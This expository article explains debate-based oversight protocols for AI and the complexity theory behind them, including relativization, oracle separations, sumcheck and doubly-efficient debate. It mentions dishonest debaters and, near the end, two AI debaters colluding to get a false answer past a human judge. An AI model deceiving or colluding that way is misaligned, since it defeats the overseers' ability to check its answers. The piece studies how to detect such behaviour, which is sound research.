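# When proving that an alignment method works would settle an open question in complexity theory

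## What an alignment guarantee claims, and the complexity theory needed to read it

An alignment guarantee is a mathematical statement that a method for training, overseeing or analysing an AI system achieves a stated safety property under stated conditions. Many researchers who try to prove such guarantees use computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory and other resources needed to solve them. Complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s how a weak but trusted party can check the work of a powerful, untrusted one. A person supervising an advanced AI system is in roughly the weak party's position. However, some proposed guarantees imply an answer to a question in complexity theory that has been open for fifty years, so proving the guarantee would also settle that question.

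### A guarantee and its conditions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a guarantee for debate, an oversight protocol in which two opposed AI systems argue before a judge. Suppose an AI carries out a task of T steps, some of which require human judgement. For example, it might review the research on caffeine and learning, where someone has to decide whether each study's method is flawed. Reading all T steps would take a person far too long. So one system, A, writes out every step, and its opponent, B, names a single step as wrong. The judge looks only at that step, asks a human a number of questions about it that does not depend on T, and declares a winner.

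If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the steps it depends on, and B can point to it. If every step is right, any step B picks will pass the judge's check. The judge also has to read which step B chose, which takes about log T bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact count for a computation written as a circuit of s logic gates. The judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits: the address of the disputed gate, the value A claims for it and the two values that feed it. For about a million gates, this is 23 bits.

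The honest debater needs computing time only slightly above T (on the order of T log T), and the dishonest one loses even with unlimited computing time. The theorem requires the judge and the human to be trustworthy, but not the debaters. The human's answers count as correct by definition. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that any party may question in one step without seeing how it works. The "right answer" is whatever the full T-step procedure would have produced with a human answering wherever it calls for one. If people are systematically mistaken about some kind of question, the winning answer will be mistaken in the same way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list flawed human judgement among their open problems. They also assume that an honest debater can predict human answers accurately, which is an empirical question. Under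 these conditions, the honest debater wins with certainty on every input and against every strategy, provided the human always gives the same answer to the same question.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists describe running time by how it grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most about nᵏ steps for some fixed k, and by convention that counts as efficient. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. A complexity class is a set of problems, usually yes-or-no questions, that some algorithm can solve within a given bound. In the examples below, N is a neural network that reads a string of bits and outputs 0 or 1, where 1 means harmful behaviour.

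| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A deterministic algorithm answers it in polynomial time | Does N output 1 on this particular input? (Run N.) |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof, a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Does some input make N output 1? (Such an input is the witness.) |
| coNP | Every "no" has a witness of that kind | Does N output 0 on every input? (An input with output 1 proves the "no".) |
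| BPP | An algorithm that flips coins answers it in polynomial time, and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input | Do two expressions built from additions and multiplications define the same polynomial? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm answers it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Two players take turns choosing the bits of N's input. Can the first force the output 1? |
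| NEXP | Every "yes" has a witness that may be exponentially long, and an algorithm can check it in exponential time | N describes an enormous map by answering whether two given countries share a border. Do three colours suffice for the map? |

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity blog, 2026) illustrates NP with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for all. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a list of conditions, each of the form "x or y or not z", can be set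 so that all the conditions hold. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers think P = NP is false.

A BPP algorithm can err because of its own coin flips, but repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as one likes. In the polynomial example, the algorithm subtracts one expression from the other and evaluates the result at a random point. The value is always zero if the two expressions agree. If they differ, it is unlikely to be zero when the point is drawn from a large enough set, as Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*. No known deterministic algorithm performs this test in polynomial time for expressions in general. Most complexity theorists nevertheless expect that P = BPP, which would mean that coin flips never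 save more than a polynomial factor.

P lies inside NP, coNP and BPP, all of these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside NEXP. Very few of these containments are known to be strict. Nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE, which contains every other class in the table except NEXP.

### Circuits and advice

A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. Checking whether exactly one of x and y is 1 takes four gates: an OR of x and y, an AND of x and y, a NOT on the result of that AND, and a final AND that combines the OR and NOT results. Since each circuit takes inputs of only one length, solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each input length n. The class P/poly contains the problems solvable by a family whose circuit size grows at most polynomially with n.

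Every problem in P is also in P/poly, because one can unroll a polynomial-time algorithm into circuits of polynomial size. P/poly also contains problems outside P, because no algorithm has to be able to find the circuits, so their designer can wire in facts that no algorithm could compute. Equivalently, P/poly is the set of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve when given a short string, called advice, that depends only on the input length. For example, no algorithm can decide for every n whether the n-th computer program ever halts, but if the input is written as a row of n ones, one bit of advice per length is enough. Researchers also use "advice" for a string that comes with a single instance, such as one string for each network under analysis.

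A circuit lower bound is a proof that a specific function needs at least a given number of gates. A counting argument shows that almost every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, since there are far more functions than small circuits. Proving such a large bound for an explicitly defined function is much harder. For functions in P, the best bound that Chukhin and colleagues report is about 3.5n. A proof that 3-SAT needs more than polynomially many gates would establish P ≠ NP, but that bound would have to be far larger than 3.5n.

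### Worst case and average case

The debate theorem holds for every input, which makes it a worst-case guarantee. An average-case guarantee covers most inputs drawn from a stated distribution, without identifying the exceptions. A network that misbehaves on one input in a million satisfies an average-case guarantee at the 99.99% level. This can matter a great deal for safety because an attacker may search for the inputs on which the network misbehaves.

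Debate research has produced both kinds of guarantee. For problems that break down into sub-claims and don't depend on small errors in a few of them, the best earlier protocol guaranteed honest debaters on all but a small fraction of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a protocol whose guarantee applies to each question separately.

Their protocol uses randomness, but its guarantee holds for every input, not just on average over inputs. For example, if a debater claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support some conclusion when at most half do, the debater must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the papers claimed as support will find a misreported one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. This bound holds for every such question, so after ten independent picks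 the false claim goes undetected with probability at most (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. An average-case guarantee can miss some inputs, and repetition does not fix that.

For hardness claims the relation is reversed, and the worst-case claim is the weaker one. "No efficient algorithm solves every instance" still allows for algorithms that handle nearly every instance people meet in practice. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, programs and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about. Cryptographers need the stronger, average-case kind of hardness, because a cipher is useless if it resists attack only for a few rare keys.

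### What it means for a guarantee to imply an open statement

An open statement is a claim that nobody has proved or refuted. An alignment guarantee G implies an open statement S if there is an argument leading from the truth of G to the truth of S. Adding that argument to a proof of G gives a proof of S, so G is at least as hard to prove as S.

For example, suppose someone proposes a deterministic method that takes any network N and computes, in polynomial time, the fraction of inputs on which N outputs 1, to within 0.1. G is the claim that the method works for every network. Any problem in BPP has a polynomial-time algorithm that flips coins. Fixing the input to that algorithm leaves a polynomial-size circuit that takes the coin flips as input and outputs yes or no, and a neural network can copy this circuit gate by gate. The network outputs 1 on at least 2/3 of the coin sequences if the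 right answer is yes, and on at most 1/3 if it is no. An estimate accurate to within 0.1 distinguishes these cases, and the method computes it without flipping coins, so if G is true, P = BPP.

The implication from G to S would refute G only if someone refuted S, and most experts believe P = BPP, so none of this is evidence that G is false. When experts disbelieve S, however, the implication is evidence against G. For example, a method that decided in polynomial time, for every network, whether any input produces the output 1 would solve 3-SAT and give P = NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson, a complexity theorist, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, so by his estimate that guarantee has at most a 4% chance of being true. The converse, "If S is true, then G", is a conditional guarantee, and a researcher can prove it without knowing anything new about S.

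A proof that a problem is "at least as hard as S" is also only as discouraging as current beliefs about the hardness of S, which can change. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT on n variables takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it since 1999, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for computation with additions and multiplications. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that the proof does not separate any of the ordinary complexity classes, and he does not expect to see P ≠ NP proved in his lifetime, by human or machine. Aaronson, by contrast, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt, for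 the first time, that a proof was not far off.

### Open statements, barriers, hardness results and impossibility theorems

People outside the field easily mistake four kinds of claim for "complexity theory rules this out". One is an open statement such as P = BPP, which nobody has proved or disproved. A guarantee that implies such a statement may still be true and even provable.

A barrier is a theorem about proof techniques. Bill Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) gives the best-known case: some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them differ, so an argument that works unchanged with any oracle cannot settle the question. This barrier leaves open whether P equals NP, but it means researchers need a different kind of argument to find out.

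A hardness result applies to every algorithm for a problem, and it usually depends on an assumption. Deciding whether some input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The proof rewrites a 3-SAT formula as a network. A unit that fires when x + y exceeds 1.5 computes AND, one that fires when x + y exceeds 0.5 computes OR, and one that fires when 1 − x exceeds 0.5 computes NOT. The NP-hardness is proven, but it rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Even then, it is a worst-case result, which means that some networks are hard to analyse but a given trained network may not be one of them.

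Li and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem that needs no such assumption. It concerns debates that split a claim into sub-claims over d levels. The sensitivity ρ of a level measures how easily a few hidden errors can flip its result (ρ = 4 in the papers' example). Suppose every level has sensitivity at least ρ, and the judge and the honest critic can use human judgement only as a black box. Then together they must consult it at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ times to be right with probability 1 − ε whatever the human answers are. With ρ = 4, five levels and a 10% error rate, this is about 820 consultations. The bound is consistent with the fixed number of questions in the 2023 theorem, which counts only the judge's questions and not the honest debater's own use of human judgement. No proof of P = NP, or of anything else, would lower the bound. A protocol could need fewer consultations only by dropping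 one of the premises, and Li and colleagues single out the black box.

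## Relativization: proofs that hold for every oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an oracle to stand for human judgement. Complexity theorists had long used oracles to find out which proof techniques could settle P versus NP. They give every algorithm access to the same black box and check whether a theorem about those algorithms still holds. *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) showed that P equals NP with one oracle and differs from NP with another, which ruled out essentially every technique known at the time.

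An oracle A is a set of bit strings. A machine with access to A can write a string on a special tape and get the answer in its next step to whether the string belongs to A. Writing an m-bit string still takes m steps. Pᴬ and NPᴬ are defined like P and NP, except that the machines that solve problems or check witnesses have access to A.

### An oracle for which P equals NP

Let A be a PSPACE-complete problem, meaning that A is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every other problem in PSPACE into it. One example is deciding whether the first player can force the output 1 in the two-player game on a neural network's input. A machine with this oracle can solve that problem in one step.

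Every problem in NPᴬ is in PSPACE. A machine without the oracle can try the witnesses one at a time, reusing the same memory, and it can compute any answer it needs from A itself because A is in PSPACE. Every problem in PSPACE is also in Pᴬ, since a machine can translate it into a single query to A. So NPᴬ is contained in Pᴬ, and the two classes are equal.

Baker and colleagues also built an oracle with this property from scratch. It contains the triple (i, x, n) exactly when the i-th NP machine, using this same oracle, can accept x in fewer than n steps. Each answer depends only on shorter strings, so the definition isn't circular. The code for the triple is at least n bits long, and a machine that runs for fewer than n steps can't write a query of that length.

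### An oracle for which they differ

For the opposite result, Baker and colleagues built an oracle B around a search problem: given n zeros, does B contain any string of n bits? This problem is in NPᴮ whatever B is, because such a string is a witness and one query to B confirms it. The construction goes through a list of all deterministic polynomial-time machines and makes each one give at least one wrong answer. For a machine that takes at most n² steps, the stage of the construction works as follows.

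1. Pick a length n greater than that of any string used so far, with n² < 2ⁿ. If n = 20, the machine can ask at most 400 questions, and there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits.
2. Run the machine on 20 zeros, using the strings already in B as its oracle.
3. If it answers "yes", add nothing. B will contain no 20-bit string, so "yes" is wrong.
4. If it answers "no", add a 20-bit string that it did not ask about. At least 1,048,176 are available. The right answer is now "yes", but the machine still answers "no", because nothing it looked at has changed.

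Later stages add only strings of more than 2ⁿ bits, here over a million. A machine that stops after 400 steps cannot query strings that long, so its error is permanent. The same argument works for slower machines with slightly longer inputs. For a limit of n⁵ steps, n = 23 is enough, since 23⁵ is about 6.4 million and 2²³ is about 8.4 million. The list includes every polynomial-time machine, so none of them solves the problem, and Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ.

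The argument depends on B having no pattern that a machine could exploit, which is true by construction. Nobody has shown that 3-SAT lacks such patterns, and a 3-SAT solver can read the whole formula and might find a shortcut in it. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity in December 2026 that he believes P ≠ NP because finding a needle in a mostly unstructured search space does not seem possible, but he added that this is not a proof.

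A small change to the construction separates NP from coNP. Suppose an NP machine is meant to accept exactly when the oracle contains no n-bit string. An accepting run can query only polynomially many strings, so we can add an n-bit string that the run did not query, and the machine will still accept, now incorrectly. Baker and colleagues found an oracle for every logically consistent set of relations among P, NP and coNP, including one for which P ≠ NP but NP = coNP.

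### Why simulation and diagonalization relativize

A proof relativizes if every step remains valid when all the machines receive the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Its conclusion then holds for every oracle.

The time hierarchy theorem, for example, states that machines with more time can solve more problems, so some problem is solvable in n³ steps but not in n². To prove this, one designs a machine D whose input, of total length n, is a program M followed by padding. D runs M on that same input and gives the opposite of M's answer, with a clock that stops D after n³ steps. Suppose some program M solved D's problem within n² steps. Simulating M takes only about log n times as many steps as running it, so with enough padding D finishes before its clock runs out. D's answer is then the opposite of M's, so M does not solve D's problem.

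This proof uses simulation, in which a machine runs another machine's program step by step, and diagonalization, in which one defines a problem so that every machine on a list gets some input wrong. (The construction of B is also a diagonalization.) Neither technique depends on what M does inside a step. If M queries an oracle, D sends the same query to its own oracle and passes the answer back. Simulation is as efficient for machines with oracles as for machines without, and the course notes *CISC 462 — Lecture 28* give this as the reason that results from diagonalization carry over. It follows, for instance, that Pᴬ differs from EXPᴬ for every oracle A, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The corresponding theorem for memory also holds for every oracle, as Lee, Liu and Okpara note in *Lecture 8* (2003).

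### Why no relativizing proof can settle P versus NP

A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also prove Pᴬ ≠ NPᴬ for the PSPACE-complete oracle A, and a relativizing proof of P = NP would also prove Pᴮ = NPᴮ, but both of these results are false. Baker and colleagues concluded that ordinary diagonalization was unlikely to prove P ≠ NP, and that a general method for simulating NP machines in polynomial time was equally unlikely. They thought studying specific, natural problems had a better chance.

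A result from October 2026 shows how a simulation can escape this limit. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that a deterministic machine can simulate T steps of an NP-type machine in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than T. Computational Complexity credits this observation to Bernardo Subercaseaux. The simulation is impossible with a suitable oracle, because an NP-type machine can confirm that the oracle contains an n-bit string in about n steps, but a deterministic machine may have to ask about all 2ⁿ strings. The proof therefore cannot relativize and must use some fact about ordinary computation that fails when machines can query an oracle.

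The limit also applies to alignment guarantees. Suppose a guarantee G implies an open statement S by an argument that relativizes, and S is false for some oracle. Then G is also false for that oracle, so no relativizing proof can establish G. An example is the earlier deterministic method that estimates, to within 0.1, how often a network outputs 1. Suppose the network takes 20-bit inputs and the method can only run it on 400 inputs of its choice. If the output is 0 every time, the network may output 0 on all inputs, or 1 on the remaining 1,048,176, which are 99.96% of the total. Even one run on a random input would almost always tell these two networks apart, but no deterministic choice of 400 inputs can do so. Putting sets of strings like these into an oracle, stage by stage as with B, makes P differ from BPP. A deterministic method that meets the guarantee therefore has to use the network's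 internal structure, and the proof that it works has to use that structure too.

Researchers know oracles that give opposite answers to P versus NP, and likewise for P versus BPP. The same is true of almost any open question of the form "does class X equal class Y?", according to *relativised complexity classes*, a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list.

### Random oracles

Researchers can design an oracle to give either answer. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill instead studied a random oracle R, which includes or omits each string according to a fair coin flip. They proved that, with probability 1, Pᴿ ≠ NPᴿ, NPᴿ ≠ coNPᴿ and Pᴿ = BPPᴿ. They also proposed that whatever holds with probability 1 for a random oracle also holds with no oracle, which became known as the random oracle hypothesis.

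The idea was attractive because coin flips favour neither side and most of the results agreed with what researchers already believed. *Relativization*, a retrospective from the early 1990s by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, named P = BPP as the exception. Researchers now expect P = BPP, so the random oracle result agrees with current opinion on that question too.

The random oracle hypothesis fails for interactive proofs. IP is the class of problems for which a powerful, untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that flips coins, and IP = PSPACE is the best-known theorem that does not relativize. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that the two classes differ for almost every oracle. Their test problem asks whether the oracle contains an odd number of n-bit strings. A PSPACE machine can check every string and keep a count. A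 verifier must accept with probability above 2/3 for some prover if the number is odd, and below 1/3 for every prover if it is even.

Adding or removing a single string changes the right answer. But a verifier that makes 400 queries about 20-bit strings queries any given one with an average probability of 0.04%, so adding or removing a typical string barely affects the best prover's chance of success. If the verifier accepts the odd oracle with probability above 2/3, it accepts the matching even one with probability above 1/3, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Chang and colleagues deduced that at every large enough length a given verifier is wrong for more than a third of oracles. The chance that it is right at all of k widely spaced lengths is at most (2/3)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

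They then changed the definition slightly, so that the verifier accepts true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, with no required gap between the two. The resulting class, IPP, also equals PSPACE, and this equality holds for every oracle. So the random oracle hypothesis holds for IPP and fails for IP, although the two classes are equal when there is no oracle.

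Fortnow argued in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994) that nobody should ever have believed the hypothesis. A random oracle contains a great deal of information that does not exist without the oracle, and one can define problems that exploit it, such as a search for strings with a certain property. In his view, a statement that holds for almost every oracle has no more support than one that holds for a single oracle, so Bennett and Gill's theorem is not evidence for P ≠ NP. Chang and colleagues were less categorical and left open whether there are identifiable kinds of problem for which results with a random oracle match those without an oracle.

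### How much an oracle result tells us

Baker and colleagues' theorem is not evidence for either answer to P versus NP, and a proved theorem can become false when an oracle is added. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports a new oracle for which quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem that has no interactive proof. Without an oracle, every problem that quantum computers can solve efficiently has an interactive proof.

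Researchers have disagreed about how strongly conflicting oracles suggest that a problem is out of reach. Some speculated early on that P versus NP might be independent of the axioms of set theory, though Fortnow reports that most dropped the idea for lack of evidence. In 1984 John Hopcroft wrote that nobody had yet solved a problem with conflicting oracles, and that people generally took this to mean such problems were "beyond the current state of mathematics". Five years later, researchers began to prove the theorems about interactive proofs, for which conflicting oracles exist. Chang and colleagues concluded that conflicting oracles are no longer strong evidence that a problem is out of reach.

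Hartmanis and colleagues went further and argued that Hopcroft's rule had been false when he stated it. In 1977 Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant had proved that machines with f(n) units of memory can solve more problems than machines with f(n) units of time. Hartmanis and colleagues constructed an oracle for which this theorem fails, even though its proof consists essentially of simulation and diagonalization, the two techniques that supposedly always relativize. The simulation fits f(n) steps of computation into about f(n)/log f(n) units of memory by recomputing intermediate results as needed. A machine with so little memory can't write down the longest questions that the original machine could ask an oracle. So it is safer to say that step-by-step simulation relativizes than that all simulation does.

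They also objected that an oracle acts on machines, not on complexity classes. IP and PSPACE contain the same problems, but a PSPACE machine can make exponentially many queries and a verifier cannot, so the two classes can differ when an oracle is added. The oracle separation of P from NP relies on a similar imbalance, because an NP-type machine can query a different string for each possible witness. Ronald Book, Timothy Long and Alan Selman showed in 1984 that if this imbalance is removed by limiting an NP-type machine to polynomially many queries across all its possible runs, any oracle that separates the two classes would prove P ≠ NP outright.

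Fortnow accepts that the interactive-proof theorems do not relativize, but thinks most of the earlier counterexamples came from giving machines improper access to the oracle. For machines with limited memory, it is unclear whether the tape used to write questions to the oracle should count towards the limit, and either choice makes some standard theorem fail. He counted hundreds of results from the two decades after 1975 and found that all relativized except some on interactive proofs. In Computational Complexity (2006) he added that very few oracle results had been followed by a proof in the opposite direction. He sees oracles mainly as a guide to which theorems are worth attempting. For example, Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman concentrated on a question about the class PP partly because no known oracle ruled out a relativizing proof, and they found one.

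On this evidence, conflicting oracles are a good reason to abandon an approach, but only a weak reason to abandon the problem. Diagonalization can still be useful in combination with other ideas. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP uses diagonalization for one of two cases, as Computational Complexity explains. Aaronson expects there to be an explanation of how the proof avoids an algebraic form of the relativization barrier, but he did not have one when he wrote about the proof.

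Hartmanis and colleagues proposed an explanation of what the exceptions have in common. Each step of an ordinary computation follows a fixed table, depends only on what is next to the machine's reading heads, and changes only a few symbols. A mathematician can therefore describe an entire run with a short formula, or recompute parts of it without storing the rest. An oracle's answer depends on the whole question, and no fixed table gives the rule for it. The theorems on interactive proofs rely on the short formula, and the 1977 theorem relies on the recomputation.

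## Human judgement as an oracle: why one prover falls short and two opposed provers do not

The theorem IP = PSPACE lets one untrusted prover convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. This would be useful for oversight, but the proof depends on turning a short formula of this kind into a polynomial, and nobody knows how to do that with a human judge. With two opposed provers, the verifier doesn't need the polynomial.

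### How sumcheck exposes a false claim

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the main tool, the sumcheck protocol, around 1990, and Adi Shamir then used their technique to prove IP = PSPACE. In the simplest case, the verifier wants to know how many settings of the variables make a formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, too many to try, so the prover states the number and the verifier tests the claim.

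They first rewrite the formula as a polynomial. NOT x becomes 1 − x, x AND y becomes xy, and x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. The polynomial agrees with the formula when every variable is 0 or 1, but one can also evaluate it at other numbers. Here we use the numbers 0 to 100 with arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. These numbers form a finite field, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

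The formula x OR y is true for three of the four settings of x and y. Suppose the prover claims it is true for all four.

1. The prover has to send a polynomial in x alone, the sum of x + y − xy over y = 0 and y = 1. The correct one is x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. To support the claim of 4, the prover sends 2x + 1 instead, with values 1 and 3.
2. The verifier checks that 1 + 3 = 4 and picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 15 there and the correct one gives 8, so the prover must now defend a new false claim, that the sum over y at x = 7 is 15.
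3. The prover has to send a polynomial in y. The correct one is 7 − 6y, with values 7 and 1. To reach 15, the prover sends 7 + y, with values 7 and 8.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 20, where the prover's polynomial gives 27. It then works out x + y − xy at the point (7, 20) without the prover's help. The result is −113, which is 89 modulo 101. Since 27 is not 89, the verifier rejects.

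In this example the verifier accepts only straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once. The random number therefore makes the false claim true with probability at most 1/101 in each round, so the prover succeeds in cheating with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%, over both rounds. For n variables, each appearing with degree at most d, and a field of p numbers, the bound is nd/p, which a large field makes negligible. a16z crypto's *The Sumcheck Protocol* describes the verifier as having exchanged a sum over 2ⁿ inputs for one evaluation at a random point.

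The proof needs slightly more for PSPACE problems such as the two-player game on a network's input. "The result is 1 for both values of y" becomes a product of two values, and "for at least one value of x" becomes the polynomial for OR. Each of these operations can double the polynomial's degree, so the full proof adds steps that reduce it. Conversely, every problem in IP is in PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible exchanges one at a time and compute the best prover's chance of success.

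### Where the proof fails for a human judge

In the last step, the verifier evaluates the polynomial at a point of the field. Tang's lecture notes *Sumcheck* include this ability in the problem statement by giving the verifier oracle access to the polynomial itself. If we replace x OR y with O(x, y), an oracle's answer to a two-bit question, the verifier needs the value at (7, 20), but the oracle accepts only bits.

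One could try to define the missing value. Exactly one polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with O on bits, and its value at (7, 20), modulo 101, is

13·O(0,0) + 82·O(0,1) + 69·O(1,0) + 39·O(1,1).

For OR this gives 82 + 69 + 39 = 190, which is again 89 modulo 101. But the formula uses all four answers, and changing any one of them changes the result. For 20-bit questions, the verifier would need 1,048,576 answers. It could ask the prover for the value instead, but it couldn't check the reply. Chang and colleagues' theorem on random oracles shows that no other single-prover protocol can avoid this problem for all of PSPACE.

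A human judge is in the same position as O. People can say whether a given study has a clear methodological flaw, but no study corresponds to the point (7, 20). In 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, drew from this a rule of thumb it called the relativisation heuristic, which says that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write in *How to Avoid Debate* that the aim of finding results that relativize drove researchers to study debate.

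The team called the rule a heuristic. It did not define a non-relativizing result exactly, and it accepted that someone may find an application that breaks the rule. The team would welcome such an application, because non-relativizing techniques are often stronger. The rule covers only messy settings in which something like a human does the checking. If a program can check the answer, researchers can use other techniques. For example, Chen and colleagues cite work on "self-proving" models, which learn to prove their answers to a verifier for computations that already have an interactive proof.

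The team also compared what it takes to reach three complexity classes with and without relativization. The largest, RE, contains every problem for which some program can confirm each "yes" answer, given enough time.

| Class | Provers needed if the proof need not relativize | Provers needed if it must |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One | Two, opposed |
| NEXP | Two that cannot communicate with each other | Two, opposed, that can be questioned as separate copies |
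| RE | Two that share entangled quantum bits | Two, opposed, with pointers into a table of unlimited size |

For NEXP, the relativizing version is cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020. The network N describes an enormous map. Prover A claims that three colours suffice, and the judge may question separate copies of A that do not know each other's answers. If no valid colouring exists, A's answers must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and B names that pair. The judge asks one copy of A for the first country's colour and another copy for the second's, then runs N once to confirm that the two share a border. N can query an oracle while it runs, because the method does not require rewriting N as a polynomial. The team described the last row of the table as silly, because no real computer has an unlimited internal state.

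### Why debate reaches PSPACE with every oracle

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced debate in 2018 and showed that DEBATE = PSPACE. In their model, two debaters with unlimited computing time, A and B, exchange polynomially many messages, and a polynomial-time judge reads them and declares a winner. A problem is in DEBATE if A can force a win whenever the answer is "yes" and B can force a win whenever it is "no". The equality still holds when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is.

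Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a classical halving argument to show that every PSPACE problem has a debate. A configuration is a complete description of a machine at one moment, including any question it is writing to the oracle. If 100 bits can describe any configuration, the machine has at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them, so it either stops within 2¹⁰⁰ steps or loops forever. Suppose A claims that the machine goes from its starting configuration to an accepting one in 2¹⁰⁰ steps, with a stopped machine staying as it is for the remaining steps.

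1. A states the configuration halfway through.
2. B chooses the first or the second half as the one that contains an error.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 100 rounds a single step remains.
4. The judge checks that step. If it is a question to the oracle, the judge asks the same question.

If A's original claim is true, A can state the correct midpoint every time, and whichever half B chooses is also true. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint A states. B chooses a false half each time, so the final step is false and the judge sees that it is.

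For the converse, a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate. It goes through all possible debates one at a time, reusing its memory, and works backwards from the judge's verdicts. A wins on its own turn if at least one message leads to a win for A, and on B's turn only if every message does. Whenever the judge's program queries the oracle, the machine makes the same query. The oracle appears nowhere else in the proof, so DEBATE = PSPACE holds for every oracle.

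With only A, the verifier would have to choose which half to check at each stage. If just one of the 2¹⁰⁰ steps is wrong, 100 coin flips would lead to it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In a debate, B solves this problem by pointing to the error. Sumcheck solves it with algebra instead, because a false claim about polynomials is false at almost every point of the field.

### Debaters with limited computing time

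An honest debater in this proof may have to follow 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 10³⁰), more than any computer can carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest debater to run in polynomial time, and call this doubly-efficient debate because both the debater and the judge are efficient. For a computation of T steps that uses S bits of memory, each honest debater in the halving protocol takes about T log T steps and the judge takes about S log T. The best single-prover protocol they cite for such computations takes the verifier about S² steps, up to logarithmic factors, and it relies on theorems that fail when the computation queries an oracle.

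In the transcript protocol from the caffeine example, A writes out every step and B names one as wrong, so the judge's work no longer depends on S. The judge asks the human at most one question to settle the dispute, and needs about l log T time if each question is l bits long. The same protocol works when A also has to propose the solution. For instance, A might write a research plan, justify it and carry it out, with the transcript recording a check of every part.

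Only the judge's queries use human time, since the debaters' queries represent a model's predictions of what people would say. After training, B still looks for errors, but no human takes part. The user relies on A's answer unless B objects.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which each answer is random. A states a probability for each answer, such as a 3/4 chance that a rater will call a certain study flawed. Each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together decide which answer A writes down, so neither debater can control the outcome. If B disputes the 3/4, the judge puts the question to many raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability.

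The theorem shows that the number of human answers in this version grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the result is. If each answer's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than Kδ. The number of answers doesn't grow with T unless K does. But with the published constants, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers even when K = 1, which is too many for anyone to run the protocol.

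Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI systems with the right incentives and equal abilities, at least one of which is truthful. Equal ability matters less for the transcript protocol, where the honest debater wins against an opponent with unlimited computing time, provided it can check all T steps itself. The other two requirements are more serious. If A and B both want the judge to accept a false answer, B can point to a correct step. Debate is meant to prevent this by training the two against each other in a game that only one can win, but the theorem does not establish whether such training produces an honest opponent.

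### How many questions a single prover saves

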